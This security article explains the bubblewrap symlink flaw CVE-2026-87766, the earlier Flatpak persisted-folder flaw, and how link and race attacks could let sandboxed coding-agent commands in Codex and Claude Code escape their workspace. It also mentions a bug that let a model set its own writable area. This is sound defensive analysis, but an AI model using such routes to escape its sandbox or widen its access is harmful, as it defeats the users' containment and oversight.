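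A launcher may mount an untrusted application's files and ask bubblewrap to create a directory inside them. If an attacker has replaced one of the parent directories with a link, bubblewrap may follow the link and create the new directory on the host.

A researcher with the username geeknik reported the flaw, now tracked as CVE-2026-87766, which affects every version before 0.12.0. The attacker needs control over files that bubblewrap uses to set up the sandbox, such as an application's image. McVittie pointed out that attackers don't usually control bubblewrap's arguments, so the risk depends on which arguments the launcher passes. An attacker can choose where the new file appears, but its name comes from the launcher.

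Bubblewrap creates the file with the permissions of whoever started it, so an attack on user 1000 can't add anything to `/etc`. The attack also works only during setup, so a program already running in the sandbox can't use it to escape, though it may be able to leave a link for the next setup.

### How `openat2` keeps a path inside the tree

The system call `openat2` opens a file under extra rules about how the kernel may follow the path. With the flag `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, the kernel treats a chosen directory as `/` for that one lookup. Bubblewrap 0.12.0 uses the top of the sandbox's tree as that directory, so an absolute symbolic link starts from there and `..` can't go above it. In *Path Safety “in the Trenches”*, a talk about the container tool runc, Sarai (2026) compared these lookups to `chroot`.

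With `openat2`, the kernel applies the rule while it follows the path. If bubblewrap instead checked each parent directory for links before creating anything, an attacker's process might add a link just after the check.

Older kernels don't have the call, so bubblewrap also includes its own version of the lookup. Sarai called the usual way to write such code, following a path one component at a time, "very finicky". According to bubblewrap's release notes, people who build it only for Linux 5.6 or later can leave out the fallback with a new option, `assume_kernel`.

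### Flatpak's persisted folders in 2024

An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-42472, involved a link at the source of a bind mount. Chris Williams found it in Flatpak's `--persist` option.

Suppose the text editor had `--persist=.foo`, which made its `~/.foo` a folder in its private directory, where it could write. The editor could replace that folder with a link to a directory it wasn't allowed to see, such as `~/.ssh`. At the next launch, bubblewrap would follow the link and mount the user's SSH keys in the sandbox. McVittie (2024) explained this in *flatpak CVE-2024-42472*, using Thunderbird as the example.

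This flaw was more serious than the 2026 bubblewrap flaw because the application could read and change existing files for as long as it ran. Another difference is that the mistake was Flatpak's, since it gave bubblewrap a source path that the application could redirect. In the 2026 flaw, bubblewrap could use the wrong location even when the launcher's arguments were reasonable.

Flatpak's first patch opened the persisted folder without following links and refused to use the folder if it was itself a link. Larsson and McVittie (2024) noted in *Don't follow symlinks when mounting persisted directories* that a link there could be innocent, for example if a user wanted to keep large files on another disk. Flatpak had no way to distinguish such a link from an attacker's, so it now rejects both.

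The patch was enough if only one copy of the application ran at a time. With two copies, the first could put the link in place while Flatpak was starting the second, after Flatpak's check but before bubblewrap's mount. Preventing this required a change to bubblewrap.

### Why a file descriptor is safer than a path

The kernel follows a path again each time a program uses it, so if `.foo` is a directory during the check and a link a moment later, the path leads to two different places. A file descriptor keeps referring to the directory the program opened.

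Flatpak's first patch held a descriptor for the directory, but passed it to bubblewrap's ordinary `--bind` option as a path in `/proc`. Bubblewrap turned this back into a normal path before mounting the directory, which gave an attacker another chance to replace it.

According to its *0.10.0* release notes, bubblewrap added `--bind-fd` and the read-only `--ro-bind-fd` in that version to avoid this problem. The launcher passes the number of an open descriptor. Bubblewrap still needs a path to make the mount, so a substitution is still briefly possible, but afterwards it compares the mounted directory's device and inode numbers with those of the descriptor. Together these numbers identify a directory whatever its path, so bubblewrap can detect a substitute.

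It also closes the descriptor after use, because the application would otherwise inherit it, along with the access it gives. Flatpak had a serious flaw in its descriptor handling in November 2026. Linuxiac's *Flatpak 1.18.6 Patches Two Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the flaw was in Flatpak's portal service and arose when an application requested a second sandbox. An application without any special permissions could reach the unfiltered D-Bus session bus and escape the sandbox completely. Descriptors prevent an attacker from redirecting a path, but the launcher still has to control which ones it passes to the application.

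The 2024 fix covered only persisted folders. Links in applications' other data directories remained a way out until Flatpak's August 2026 update.

Other container tools have had similar flaws. Sarai listed 14 from 2017 to 2025 in which a program followed a path that someone else could change. One affected runc, which hides sensitive kernel files from a container by mounting `/dev/null` over them. While runc was setting up a container, another process could replace that `/dev/null` with a link to a kernel setting, and runc would then mount the setting so that the container could write to it. Codex also hides files with `/dev/null`, but it takes the device from the host, where an ordinary user can't replace it.

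### An agent's workspace as setup material

CVE-2026-87766 works only during setup, but that limit is less reassuring for coding agents than for Flatpak applications. A Flatpak application that leaves a link in its private directory has to wait until the user starts it again. Codex and Claude Code set up a new sandbox for each command, over a workspace that earlier commands could change, and the next command may run a few seconds later.

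McVittie's advisory mentions Flatpak and similar application frameworks but not coding agents, so the extent to which the flaw affects agents has to be inferred. An agent's commands can write to the files that bubblewrap uses during setup. An attack would also require bubblewrap to create something below a directory that a command could replace with a link.

Both agents have bubblewrap create placeholders for protected files that don't exist yet. The parent of `.codex` is the workspace itself, which a command normally can't replace because the directory above it is read-only. A placeholder for `.claude/settings.json` looks riskier because its parent, `.claude`, is inside the workspace. If a launcher didn't check for links, a command might be able to replace `.claude` with one before the next setup.

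Codex checks protected paths for symbolic links and blocks any it finds by mounting `/dev/null` there, as OpenAI documented in April 2026. A background process left over from an earlier command could still change the path after the check, much as a second copy of a Flatpak application could in 2024. With bubblewrap 0.12.0, a link added after the check can't lead the setup into `/oldroot`.

An attacker would probably gain little from such a placeholder, because it is an empty file whose name the launcher chose. It could still cause trouble if another program treats an empty file differently from a missing one. Codex gives its commands a read-only view of the host, but that presumably wouldn't prevent this on an older bubblewrap, because `/oldroot` is a separate view of the same files and isn't read-only.

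The risk would be greater if an agent repeated Flatpak's 2024 mistake and used a workspace path that the sandboxed program could replace as the source of a writable mount. The program could replace that path with a link and gain write access to a directory elsewhere on the machine. `--bind-fd` would help, but Codex also supports copies of bubblewrap too old to have it.

With agents, the sixth assumption still holds for `/usr`, which an ordinary user can't change. It can't hold for the workspace, because an agent's commands are supposed to change the files there. Before each command, a launcher therefore has to treat every path in the workspace as possibly hostile.

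### Link problems that agent makers have fixed

Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.64 that let a sandboxed command cause changes to files outside the workspace. The command could create a link in the workspace to a place outside it. If Claude Code later wrote to a path through that link, its main process changed the file outside the workspace without asking the user. The main process runs outside the sandbox, so bubblewrap played no part in following the link.

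The command couldn't write outside the workspace, and Claude Code normally wouldn't without permission, but together they could. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* lists a severity of 7.7 out of 10 and says a reliable attack required prompt injection. The attacker didn't have to wait for another sandbox to start, because the main process was already running.

A second Claude Code flaw combined links with Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. It let a malicious repository overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026). This flaw concerned the Seatbelt sandbox on macOS.

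OpenAI's work on links began because they made shell commands and file edits fail in Codex. If `/home/user/project` is a link to `/data/project`, commands use the first path, but bubblewrap needs the second for its mount. Codex converted the first to the second too early, so its permission rules no longer matched the paths that commands used. In April 2026, OpenAI changed Codex to keep the original path for its rules and use the real one for mounts. It also added a test to make sure that Codex doesn't make a link's target writable when the link leads out of the workspace.

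A model can also influence setup without a link. In 2025, before Codex used bubblewrap, it had a bug that let the model set the writable area by choosing a working directory, even one outside the folder where the user had started. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.39.0 by checking the boundary first, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025).

Attackers can also use configuration files. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker run code if the user opened a malicious folder in Codex. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

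None of these reports describes bubblewrap itself following a workspace link during an agent's setup. That attack is a plausible consequence of CVE-2026-87766, but no example has been published.

### Which copies have the fix

Debian 13 has the fix, but Debian 11 and 12 remain vulnerable. Debian's *CVE-2026-87766* gives the reason as an "intrusive backport due to a complete rewrite".

Red Hat rated the flaw high. Its *CVE-2026-87766 bubblewrap* (2026) lists updates for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 released on 19 October 2026, almost eight weeks after the announcement, and another for version 9 released on 11 November. McVittie, who isn't a Fedora developer, commented there that he believed Fedora's supported releases already had 0.12.0.

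Updating the system's bubblewrap package doesn't update the copies bundled with other programs. Flatpak can be built with its own copy, which its developers updated to version 0.12 in Flatpak 1.18.3 on 22 September, according to Linuxiac's *Flatpak 1.18.3 Released With Security and Regression Fixes* (2026).

Codex also bundles a copy of bubblewrap. The copy OpenAI added in February 2026 included the release notes for version 0.11.0 (bubblewrap, 2024), a version that has the flaw. Codex still bundled a copy in November, and its release notes from 27 October to 18 November, collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list no update to 0.12.0. OpenAI could have updated it in September or earlier in October, so it is unclear whether the current copy has the fix.

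For many users this doesn't matter, because Codex uses the bundled copy only when it finds no `bwrap` on the search path. Installing a fixed package from the distribution is enough. On Debian 12, however, this means Codex uses the vulnerable system package even if OpenAI has fixed the bundled copy. A user there could build version 0.12.0 and put it earlier on the search path.

On Linux, Claude Code requires bubblewrap to be installed, so its users depend on their distribution for the fix. A distribution may add the fix to an older version, so its security notice is a better guide than the version number alone.
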